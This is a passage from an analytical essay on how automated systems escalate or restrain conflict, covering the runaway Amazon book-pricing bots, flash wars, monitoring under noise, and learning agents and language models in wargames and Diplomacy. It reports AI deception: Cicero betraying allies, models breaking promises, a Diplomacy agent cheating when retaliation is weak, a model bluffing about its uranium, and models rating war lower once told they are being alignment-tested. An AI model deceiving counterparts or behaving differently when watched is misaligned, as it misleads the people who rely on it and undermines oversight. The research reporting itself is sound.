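The two goals partly overlap, however. A planner would welcome restraint that needed no threats, and where states attack mainly out of fear, a less threatening system might make war less likely. The danger is that developers could remove the threat without noticing. To check, they could adapt Tran and Yu's method by copying a simulated conflict before and after each update, forcing one side to attack, and comparing the responses.

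## The Amazon book that reached 23 million dollars: speed and misread signals

In April 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for well over a million dollars each, while used copies started at $35.54. Two booksellers' programs had driven up the prices without learning anything or threatening each other. Each set its price by a fixed rule based on the other's price, and neither rule had an upper limit.

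### Two rules that multiplied

Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, worked out both sellers' pricing rules by checking the page repeatedly. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, he explains that a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged enough extra to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it.

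Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it doubled roughly every three days. A price starting at $100 would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, and eight rounds later, on 18 April, it peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

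Either rule would have been harmless against a seller that left its price alone. If a competitor charges a steady $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and the prices stay there. The price spirals only when the two rules respond to each other and their factors multiply to more than 1, so testing each program separately against fixed prices would not have revealed the problem.

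Two military systems could escalate the same way even if neither was designed to. Suppose each responds to an attack in exact proportion, but its sensors overstate every incoming attack by 10 percent. Each round of two responses then multiplies the violence by 1.21, so the violence doubles in fewer than four rounds. People would have a few days to notice this at one round a day, but less than four seconds at one round a second.

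The booksellers' spiral ended easily because bordeebook's rule followed the price down as automatically as it had followed it up. A military system might not reciprocate a conciliatory move. Most of the Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested responded to a price rise, which is a conciliatory move between competitors, with a price cut. Eisen and his acquaintances began thinking of ways to exploit prices they could predict to the fifth digit. Likewise, someone who knew how two military systems responded to each other could deliberately start a spiral between them.

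### No trading halt in a war

Defense One's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) used the book's price as a warning about autonomous weapons. The essay, published the week governments met in Geneva to debate such weapons, argued that they could lead to war unexpectedly.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, drew a similar warning from stock markets in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). In these markets, where microseconds can be worth millions of dollars, trading programs have caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, automated systems would escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. Regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but Scharre points out that battlefields have no such safeguard.

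A trading halt works because an exchange can stop everyone at once, but no one has that power over two opposing armies. Each army can switch off only its own systems, and it risks an attack while they are off. Two governments could agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, but each would need a way to check that the other's software had stopped.

Slowing automated systems down gives people time to intervene but doesn't ensure that they will. The booksellers' programs each changed their price only about once a day, and the price still passed 23 million dollars before anyone corrected it.

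### When faster answers help

Speed can also support restraint if each side sees every move correctly, because a quick response leaves less time to profit from a deviation. The German petrol stations, for example, matched price cuts within minutes.

In the simulated duopoly, restraint required a discount factor of at least about 0.39. Two very impatient sellers might value a dollar next year at only 10 cents today. If each took a year to respond to a price cut, the discount factor for one period would be 0.1, and restraint would fail. Responding in a month would raise it to about 0.83, and any response time under about five months would be fast enough for restraint to hold.

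Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, note that when monitoring is perfect, shortening the time between moves has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, which makes future payoffs count for more. They show that this does not hold when monitoring is imperfect.

### Price wars that nobody started

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) provides the standard model of restraint under noisy monitoring. Several firms choose how much to produce, and each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. The price can fall because a rival has overproduced or because demand is weak. The firms therefore use a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint.

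In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. If the firms ignored low prices, each could gain by overproducing, because the others would attribute the low price to weak demand. Joining a price war is each firm's best choice for the same reason that joining Friedman's permanent punishment is.

Retaliation between two armed rivals would therefore not prove that either had attacked, or even that deterrence had stopped working. Occasional mistaken retaliation may be unavoidable if the threat is to work the rest of the time.

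Green and Porter thought such a scheme could arise tacitly, but was so complex that an explicit agreement was the more natural assumption. Learning programs might also struggle to develop one. The programs in the main experiments never had to distinguish a price cut from bad luck.

### Why frequent moves can destroy cooperation

When signals are noisy, a shorter period also gives each side less evidence for each decision. Suppose overproducing lowers a day's average price by as much as that average typically varies by chance. Over 100 days, random variation largely cancels out, and the drop is ten times the typical variation. Over a hundredth of a day, the drop is only a tenth of the typical variation. A firm that decides that often must either let most cheating pass or start many price wars by mistake.

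Sannikov and Skrzypacz's 2007 paper *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* proved that this problem can make collusion between two firms impossible. The result applies when the firms can respond quickly, noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, and the signal depends only on total output, so it doesn't reveal who cheated. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the competitive level. They do best when that time is long enough to gather evidence but short enough to limit the gain from cheating.

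Fast-moving firms could not solve this by collecting evidence for a while before deciding whether to punish, because they would see the evidence building up and adjust to it. If prices had been high so far, a price war would be unlikely, and a firm could safely overproduce for the rest of the review period. If prices had been low, both firms would want to cut output to prevent a war, and each would expect the other to do part of the cutting, which makes overproducing early on more attractive.

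Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with a cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to monitor a target price, and when prices fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers", although ADM was overproducing. The cartel then had a trade association collect output figures from each firm every month, and any firm that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. These figures came more slowly than market prices, but they showed which firms had cheated.

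A laboratory experiment with human players partly supports the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people choose output in a repeated market with noisy prices, and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. Being able to respond quickly no longer helped them collude, which is a weaker result than the theorem's prediction that fast enough responses destroy collusion.

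Many attacks are sudden events, which the theorem excludes. Pearce and his co-authors studied such events and, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount, found that the results depend on what the event suggests. If it suggests cheating, limited cooperation can survive frequent moves, because the players can punish when the event occurs. If it suggests good behaviour, cooperation becomes impossible when both sides follow the same strategy. Most short periods pass without such an event even when everyone cooperates, so its absence is almost no evidence of cheating. Speed may therefore do less harm to restraint over missile strikes, which are hard to miss, than over slow intrusions into computer networks or a gradual military build-up.

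### One false alarm in a million

Even when attacks are sudden and obvious, a system that makes more decisions has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a system wrongly detects an attack once in every million decisions, with each error independent of the others. At one decision an hour, it will raise a false alarm about once in 114 years. At one decision a second, it will do so about once every 12 days. To match the slower system, the faster one would need an error rate of one in 3.6 billion. If both sides had such systems, false alarms would be twice as frequent.

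A system could check every second but respond only after three alarms in a row. This would delay its response by two seconds, but if errors really were independent, it would respond to a false alarm only about once in 30 billion years.

But real errors are often related, because a broken sensor or an object that looks like a missile can produce the same wrong reading second after second. A fast system would then have fewer separate false alarms than the calculation suggests, but checking the same sensor again would do little to catch them. The system would need evidence from a different kind of sensor or from a person, and either could take much longer than two seconds.

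### Errors that only one side knows about

What happens after a false alarm depends partly on whether both sides know it was false. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that take turns moving first. Each state either wants peace if the other does or always attacks, and neither knows which kind it is facing. A peaceful act sometimes looks hostile. The states care only about the current round, so the model isolates the effect of misread signals on trust from threats of future punishment.

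Two normal states eventually settle into peace if both can see when an act has come across as hostile. A state whose peaceful act looked hostile understands why the other has turned aggressive, and it can keep acting peacefully until the other side sees its actions correctly.

If neither state knows what the other saw, a single early error can trap both in permanent conflict. Suppose state A acts peacefully, but state B mistakes this for an attack and responds aggressively. A doesn't know about the mistake, so it takes B's aggression as evidence that B is hostile. A then becomes aggressive too, which seems to confirm B's belief that A attacked first. The conflict becomes permanent when the apparent attack destroys so much trust that neither side will risk another peaceful move.

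Making such errors rarer may not help much. In a version of the model where each state remembers only the latest move, conflicts start by accident and eventually end. When errors are rarer, an apparent attack is stronger evidence of hostility, so each conflict lasts longer. Even as errors become extremely rare, the share of time spent in conflict doesn't fall to zero.

This suggests that two states with automated forces might gain more from telling each other what their systems detected than from improving their sensors. They would probably hesitate to share this information, because it would also reveal what their sensors can and cannot detect.

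False alarms can also encourage real attacks. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence model, the defender wants to retaliate only if an attack really happened. Suppose it retaliates when an alarm is at least as likely to be real as false. If peaceful behaviour sets off an alarm 1 percent of the time, the attacker can attack about 1 percent of the time before real attacks become as common as false alarms. If the rate is 10 percent, it can attack about 9 percent of the time. The defender also has to retaliate after a larger share of alarms, because the attacker can no longer avoid punishment as reliably by holding back.

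### Retaliating against the right enemy

When there are several possible attackers, a defender also has to work out which one is responsible. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish between false alarms, undetected attacks and attacks blamed on the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi. It first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A system programmed to retaliate within seconds would have had to act on the initial suspicion of Iraq.

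When one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the others have more reason to attack too. Suppose a defender faces two rivals that are equally likely to attack and equally hard to trace, so each is 50 percent likely to be responsible for any attack. If the first starts attacking three times as often as the second, the probability that the second is responsible falls to 25 percent. A defender that requires 40 percent certainty will no longer retaliate against the second rival, which can then attack more freely. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence exploited this kind of suspicion during the 2018 Winter Olympics, when it routed a cyberattack through North Korean internet addresses.

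Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some other improvements in attribution weaken it. Suppose a defender's alarms are right 60 percent of the time, and it retaliates whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. New software then divides the alarms into two equal groups, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The defender now has better information, but it stops retaliating after the weaker alarms, which include a quarter of the real attacks it detects. Attackers exploit this until attacks are common enough to justify retaliating after the weaker alarms too.

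A defender can avoid some of this by committing to a rule in advance, perhaps through an automated system. Baliga and colleagues show that the best rule doesn't always call for more retaliation, and may call for less when the attacker's identity is especially unclear. They had recommended a similar policy for the United States in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), with strong retaliation when the source of a cyberattack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

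### What forgiveness costs

The damage from a false alarm also depends on how long the punishment lasts. Calvano and colleagues' programs usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods of a price cut, so a mistaken punishment would have cost them little. But a short punishment also costs a real cheat less.

Green and Porter's formula, applied to the figures from the simulated duopoly, shows how much deterrence a seller gives up. Suppose that in 5 percent of the periods in which both sellers charge the monopoly price, a false alarm starts a price war at the competitive price. The advantage of this arrangement over permanent competition, in today's terms, is

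(M − N) / [1 − δ + q × (δ − δ^(k+1))]

where q is the chance of a false alarm and k is the number of periods the price war lasts. Without false alarms, the advantage would be 0.115 / 0.05, or 2.30. The last column below shows how likely a real price cut must be to start a war for the threat to outweigh the one-off gain of 0.074.

| Length of price war | Advantage over competition | Chance of punishment needed to deter a price cut |
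|---|---|---|
| One period | 2.20 | 76% |
| Five periods | 1.89 | 23% |
| Permanent | 1.18 | 12% |

Permanent punishment would deter cheating even if most price cuts went unpunished, but false alarms would waste almost half the benefit of restraint. A more forgiving one-period price war would waste very little, but it works only if the sellers catch about three-quarters of real cuts.

Armed rivals often cannot, especially in cyberspace, so a forgiving policy might leave small attacks worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss "salami tactics", Schelling's term for taking a little at a time because the defender can't make clear what would trigger a conflict. They describe a possible remedy, a fixed threshold beyond which the defender always responds. It works if both sides are patient and a serious violation produces an unmistakable signal that both can see. If only the defender sees the signal,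 the defender is tempted to let violations pass, because the other side can't tell that the threshold wasn't enforced.

The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that a mistaken punishment ends and both sellers can then carry on as before. A military response may kill people or destroy weapons, and the other side may not forgive it. Waiting for better evidence avoids some of these mistakes, but a state can wait only if its forces would survive a first strike. If it expects to lose them within minutes, it has a strong reason to let a machine respond immediately, even though the machine will sometimes respond to an attack that never happened.

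## Agents trained to play at war

The pricing programs had a shared interest in restraint because both sellers earned more at high prices than in a price war. Military systems rewarded only for winning have no such shared interest, because the game is zero-sum and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Whether learning agents that can attack each other can also learn to restrain each other therefore depends first on what their designers reward.

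### What a war has to cost

In this invented example, two sides, A and B, can each attack or hold back. If only one side attacks, it takes 3 points of territory from the other. A's payoff is listed first.

| What the sides do | War is free | Any fighting costs each side 2 | Any fighting costs each side 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A attacks | 3, −3 | 1, −5 | −1, −7 |
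| Both attack | 0, 0 | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

If war itself reduces neither side's payoff, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and permanent war leaves both as well off as peace. The restraint condition gives a threshold of (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. The folk theorem cannot support restraint in any two-player zero-sum game. The lowest payoffs that the two sides can force on each other add up to zero, so no outcome gives both sides more than these minimums.

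When the cost is 2, the game has the same structure as Harrington's pricing example, and the threshold falls to (1 − 0) / (1 + 2), or one third. When the cost is 4, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but a side that expects an attack still prefers to fight (−4 instead of −7), as in the security dilemma.

Deterrence also requires that conflict harm the attacker. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of neural-network agents to collect apples on a small grid. Each agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earned nothing in itself, but it left all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. The researchers call the length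 of removal the "cost of conflict", but the victim bears it, so increasing it makes shooting first more attractive. The agents also acted only on what they could currently see and had no memory of who had fired, so they couldn't have learned to retaliate.

### Attempts to train deterrence directly

Two recent projects apply reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, to deterrence itself. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence* uses the Mutual Deterrence Game, an experimental game for testing theories of how people respond to threats. In a simulation, a learning agent played the game repeatedly and inferred its adversary's preferences, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or of the defender's losses, in order to model how the adversary would escalate. The agent is intended to advise human decision-makers. It learns to predict an opponent, so the project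 doesn't show two agents learning to deter each other.

The other project, *Teaching Machines to Deter* (Taylor, 2026), comes closer. For this undergraduate honours project at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, Taylor had two agents learn to play a simplified zero-sum deterrence game. Both overwhelmingly chose an action called Maintain, which keeps the status quo, and mostly avoided escalation and restraint. Taylor concludes that patterns consistent with deterrence can arise naturally from this kind of learning.

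The learning method explains much of this result. Taylor's agents used minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning for two-player zero-sum games that values the next situation by what the agent can guarantee against the most damaging opponent:

value of s′ = max over own strategies of [min over opponent's actions of expected Q]

Suppose escalating could leave an agent 1 point down at worst, restraint 2 points down, and maintaining no points down. An agent trained with minimax-Q would maintain, even against an opponent that never retaliated, because the method prepares for the worst possible reply and ignores how the opponent tends to reply. A threat works by changing what the other side expects its opponent to do, but minimax-Q does not use such expectations.

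The rewards also favored caution. Taylor penalized agents for escalating and for being the only vulnerable side, and rewarded them for restraint. The agents had to learn the combined effect of these rewards, but their caution came from the rewards and the worst-case assumption. A strictly zero-sum game also cannot represent a war that both sides lose, because whatever one side loses through escalation, the other gains.

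*MiniHedgemony*, a course project by two Stanford students, Wang and Soatto, trained an attacker and a defender in a simplified 20-turn version of a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. Under the game's own scoring, the agents improved steadily for about 50 generations. When the students added a penalty for losses or for taking action, both sides often became passive and waited for the game to end. Wang and Soatto count this as a training failure, but to an outside observer the quiet games would have looked like stable deterrence.

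The attacker's skill rating also rose about 1.8 times as fast as the defender's for the same amount of training, though the defender started higher. Wang and Soatto suggest that an attacker can perfect a few tactics while a defender has to prepare for many. The result comes from one small, deliberately lopsided game, but if the pattern held elsewhere, equal training on both sides would favour attack.

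### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy offers a much richer conflict. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders are carried out at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another to dislodge a defender, so neighbours have reason to work together. The game is still zero-sum overall, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, for example when a truce on their shared border frees units to attack elsewhere.

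In the version of Diplomacy without messages, players can communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for this version entirely through self-play. They then ran games in which one agent played against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally strong, each would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3 percent.

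| One agent | Six opponents | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played well in a two-player version, France against Austria, where it beat top human players with an average score of 87 percent over 26 games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player has no allies to coordinate with. With seven players, a support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly, so two allies have to expect the same plan. Each training run seems to have settled on its own conventions, much as the pricing programs did before their high prices collapsed with new partners.

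DORA's skill also did not protect it from an opponent trained specifically to beat it. When the researchers held DORA fixed in the two-player version and trained another agent against it, that agent won 90.5 percent of the time. A military system held fixed in the same way could be just as vulnerable, even if it had beaten every human expert.

Meta, where the DORA team worked, soon had a remedy for the problem of conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus to pursue

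expected score − λ × (distance from the way people play)

The larger λ is, the more the agent imitates people rather than pursuing its score. During training, Diplodocus modeled players as staying fairly close to human habits, while its own play followed those habits less strictly. In 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it had the highest average scores among all players with more than two games. Records of human games supplied the shared expectations that self-play alone had failed to produce. Rival states would have much less data to learn from, because there is no large record of wars between automated forces.

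Even with that anchor, its moves could look hostile. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player named Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of his home centres early. Experienced players often read that as an act of war.

### Punishing broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind let Diplomacy-playing agents make agreements and then tested what happened when some of them cheated. The agents had learned the game from human games and then from reinforcement learning. The researchers froze the agents' policies and added a procedure for negotiating. In one version, two players could agree to a one-turn peace, in which neither would move into the other's provinces or help anyone else do so. In the other, they could agree on exact orders for every unit.

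When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. Once agents could break agreements, one type, the conditional deviator, won two to three times as often as agents that always complied. It picked whichever move looked best on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement.

One defence was to stop negotiating with a cheat for the rest of the game, which cut the cheat's advantage but didn't always remove it. The stronger defence was a sanctioning agent. Once a partner broke an agreement, it chose its moves to maximise

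own chance of winning − α × the cheat's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20 percent chance of winning and the cheat 30 percent, while another would give them 17 and 15 percent. The first move scores −0.10 and the second 0.02, so the agent gives up three points of its own chances to halve the cheat's. This solves the problem of credibility by force, because the agent's new objective makes it want to punish. When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than they did.

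The researchers next tuned a deviator against six sanctioning agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from cheating was above one threshold while the other players' power to retaliate was below another. The researchers tuned it by finding the pair of thresholds with which it won most often.

| | One-turn peace | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the tuned deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
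| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |

Ignoring draws, an advantage of 1.7 percent means winning about 14.5 percent of games, when an even share is 14.3 percent. Sanctions therefore made cheating rare and of little benefit. But the deviator cheated only when the others could no longer punish it effectively. It won just over half of the games in which it cheated, though it was probably already ahead in many of them.

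Sanctioning also depended on the number of players. An agent that cheats one partner after another in Diplomacy makes several enemies. In a contest between two rivals, a cheat would face only one punisher, which it might have just crippled. Kramár and colleagues also found that a group of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, because punishing hurts the punisher too, and agents that kept learning might stop doing it.

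Later agents negotiated in ordinary language. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy with people, and its designers tried to make it honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that re-examined its games, found that it betrayed allies once the alliances no longer helped it win. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measures what share of their promises the models break.

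### Changing what counts as winning

Cicero's betrayals fit its objective, since Diplomacy has only one winner unless the players agree to a draw. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the objective. Each year, a player receives one point for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of its military units, so a player with six centres and two units gets four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Each unit therefore lowers its owner's score by one point a year, and all seven players can score well in the same game.

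Mukobi and colleagues prove that general disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes a neutral centre, disbands its units at the end of an agreed year, and seizes the centres of anyone who breaks the arrangement. The earlier they disarm, the more points everyone earns. The only date that fails is two years before the end, because a cheat then has time to rearm and seize undefended centres but the others don't have time to respond. The proof covers only Nash equilibrium, so the threats to punish cheats need not be credible.

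When language models played this version on the full map, they took fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy, and most groups earned high scores by disarming together. Rewarding peace made the models more peaceful, but they were easy to exploit.

### Retaliation by design

Agents may not learn restraint even when conflict leaves all of them worse off. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) changed the video game Pong so that a player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2, which lowered their combined reward. Two agents trained selfishly against each other still learned to score. In a second game, Coins, an agent gained 1 for any coin it picked up, but the other agent lost 2 if the coin was its colour. Selfish agents learned to pick up coins of both colours.

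Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built the retaliation themselves. They trained two policies, a cooperative one that maximised the players' total payoff and a selfish one, and wrote a rule for switching between them:

1. Start with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by the partner, simulate how the game would continue and estimate how much more the partner stands to gain than it would have by cooperating.
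3. Add up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for k turns.
4. Set k so that the partner loses more than it gained, with a safety margin, and then return to cooperation.

If a partner had gained 3 points by cheating, each turn of punishment cost it 0.5, and the margin required a loss of more than 4, k would be 9. In Coins, the rule did nearly as well as unconditional cooperation when it played a copy of itself:

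| Strategy | Average payoff against a copy of itself | Payoff against a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Retaliate, then forgive | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Retaliate permanently | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the forgiving rule made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Permanent retaliation failed because it treated any unexpected move as cheating, so even two cooperative agents soon set it off. The forgiving rule responded to what a move gained, so it could ignore harmless differences in style. A new agent trained to play Coins against this rule learned to cooperate, but one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

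A developer could write a comparable rule for a military system, but the rule requires an estimate of what each move is worth to the opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich could train on both players' rewards, whereas a state has to guess its enemy's. The score of −16 resulted from repeatedly offering peace to a selfish partner, and in a war one such offer could be fatal.

### Reciprocity that agents learned

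The best evidence that agents can learn mutual restraint without a hand-written rule comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, but those that spent half their games against another learner and half against a wide range of fixed, randomly chosen strategies learned to cooperate with each other.

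The researchers broke the process into stages. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies, and it learned to work out, within a single game, whom it was facing and how best to respond. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned extortion, steering its opponent into cooperating while keeping a larger share for itself. When two extortionists trained together, each pushed the other into cooperating more. When the researchers told agents at the start whom they were facing, the agents no longer had to work it out, and they went back to defecting.

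Variety in training may therefore help agents deal with unfamiliar partners, which both the pricing programs and DORA failed to do. But the victim of a defection in this game lost only a few points and could always respond. The game also had a fixed last round. The researchers consider 100 rounds a good approximation to an endless game for the small networks they used, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

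| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Costs of escalation and a worst-case learning method | That the status quo was safest |
| Kramár and colleagues | Agreements and the rule for punishing a breach | When a breach would go largely unpunished |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | When to retaliate, for how long, and when to forgive | How to cooperate and how to compete; in a new partner, that cheating didn't pay |
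| Weis and colleagues | Payoffs that favour cooperation and a varied set of opponents | How to influence an opponent, and then to cooperate |

Weis and colleagues' agents learned the most on their own, but they played a game in which no attack could disarm a player. In Diplomacy, players can lose the means to strike back. The designers had to program the punishment for that game, and the tuned deviator learned to wait until its opponents were too weak to retaliate.

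## Language models in a game where one attack ends everything

The agents in Diplomacy could usually fight back after a partner broke an agreement, though not once they had become too weak. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game that ends as soon as anyone attacks, so the victim never gets to respond. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war, almost always in the first period.

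### Attack or do nothing

In each period, two agents choose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing. If neither attacks, the game continues. The agents get no numerical payoffs, only a ranking of the four outcomes from best to worst:

1. attacking while the other agent does nothing
2. both doing nothing
3. both attacking
4. doing nothing while the other agent attacks

Harrington's pricing example has the same order, but there an undercut seller can respond in the next period.

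Each agent's prompt contains the rules, the ranking and the current period number, and describes the length of the game as unknown, although every game stops after ten periods. From the second period on, an agent also sees its own earlier choices and reasoning. It doesn't see the other agent's choices but can work them out, because an attack would have ended the game.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents the game would last exactly ten periods, or let them send each other non-binding public messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version against copies of themselves, for a total of 80 per version.

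| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: games ending in war | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Share of agents that attacked | 49% | 62% | 83% | 26% |

(The rates for single models follow from the changes that Chupilkin reports for each, and the last row from his counts of attackers.)

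Each rate comes from 20 games, so a difference of five percentage points is one game. GPT-5 attacked so often in the basic game that the changes had little room to raise its attack rate, and messages barely lowered it. Sonnet never attacked a copy of itself unless there was a third agent or a known end. Chupilkin did not pair different models, but Sonnet's restraint would probably have led to the worst outcome for it in most games against GPT-5.

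In 25 of the 52 wars in the basic game, only one of the two agents attacked, although both ran the same model and their first prompts differed only in the agent's name. Whether war broke out in the first period often depended on little more than random variation in the model's output.

### A third agent, a known end and messages

Adding an agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attacker is enough to end the game. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 to 62 percent. In 33 of the 65 wars with three agents, all three attacked at once.

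Knowing which period was the last had the largest effect. Gemini reasoned back from period 10 to period 1, as in the classic argument about games with a fixed last round, and concluded that it should attack at once. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period, as the argument predicts, so the models followed the theory more closely than people usually do. The argument presumably appears many times in their training text, and they might not apply it so strictly to a conflict that looked less like an exercise.

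In the first period, there were 33 wars when agents could send messages and 51 when they could not. After that, there was one war in each condition. Chupilkin attributes the lower war rate with messages to signalling and reciprocity, and some agents did try to build trust. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a period in advance, to rule out surprise. But as Chupilkin describes the set-up, agents could not read each other's messages until the following period, so what they told each other cannot explain a drop that came entirely in the first period. They may have held back because they knew the other agent would read what they wrote, or because the mention of a public channel made the game look like a test of cooperation.

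### What the models thought they were playing

The agents' stated reasons point to an ambiguity in the game. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet wrote that attacking would give up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one. Both can be right because the ranking doesn't specify whether an agent collects a payoff in every period or only once. If it collects only once, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, but if it collects in every peaceful period, holding back may be better, depending on amounts that the prompt doesn't give. We therefore can't tell from the 65 percent figure whether the models attacked when they should have held back.

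Chupilkin also sorted the agents' reasons by type. In the basic game, agents argued for cooperating because they did not know when the game would end in about half of the entries, and for attacking first as a precaution in 28 percent. These shares mostly describe the peaceful games, because a ten-period peace produces 20 entries and a first-period war produces only two. He warns against treating the entries as direct evidence of how the models decide.

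All the results come from one prompt design. Chupilkin argues that nobody could test every wording, but shows that the order of the four versions stays the same whichever model he leaves out. His later work suggests that wording can matter a lot. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's rating went down and the average fell to 7.3. Without that sentence, the forecast chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than casualties, cost or public support did. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 of them. These models had no opponent, so the experiment can't show how the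 same sentence would affect the game.

Newer models have also played a game in which a side that launches a nuclear weapon alone wins, but both sides lose if they launch in the same turn. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches in which each side built an economy on a partly hidden map and, if it chose, a nuclear weapon. Forty-six matches ended with a launch by one side and none by the other. Ricci attributes the lack of retaliation mainly to the rules, which keep launches secret until they land, so a victim could retaliate only by happening to launch in the same turn.

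The models accepted only one of 14 peace offers in those matches, and that offer came with a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium that a launch requires, although it had 24. Its opponent, GLM 5.2, had 11 and accepted the draw. A threat could therefore work before a launch, but the victim had none left to make once a missile was on its way.

### When the punisher may be gone

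Sellers can repeat and reverse a price war, but a successful first strike may give the attacker a permanent gain and leave the victim unable to retaliate.

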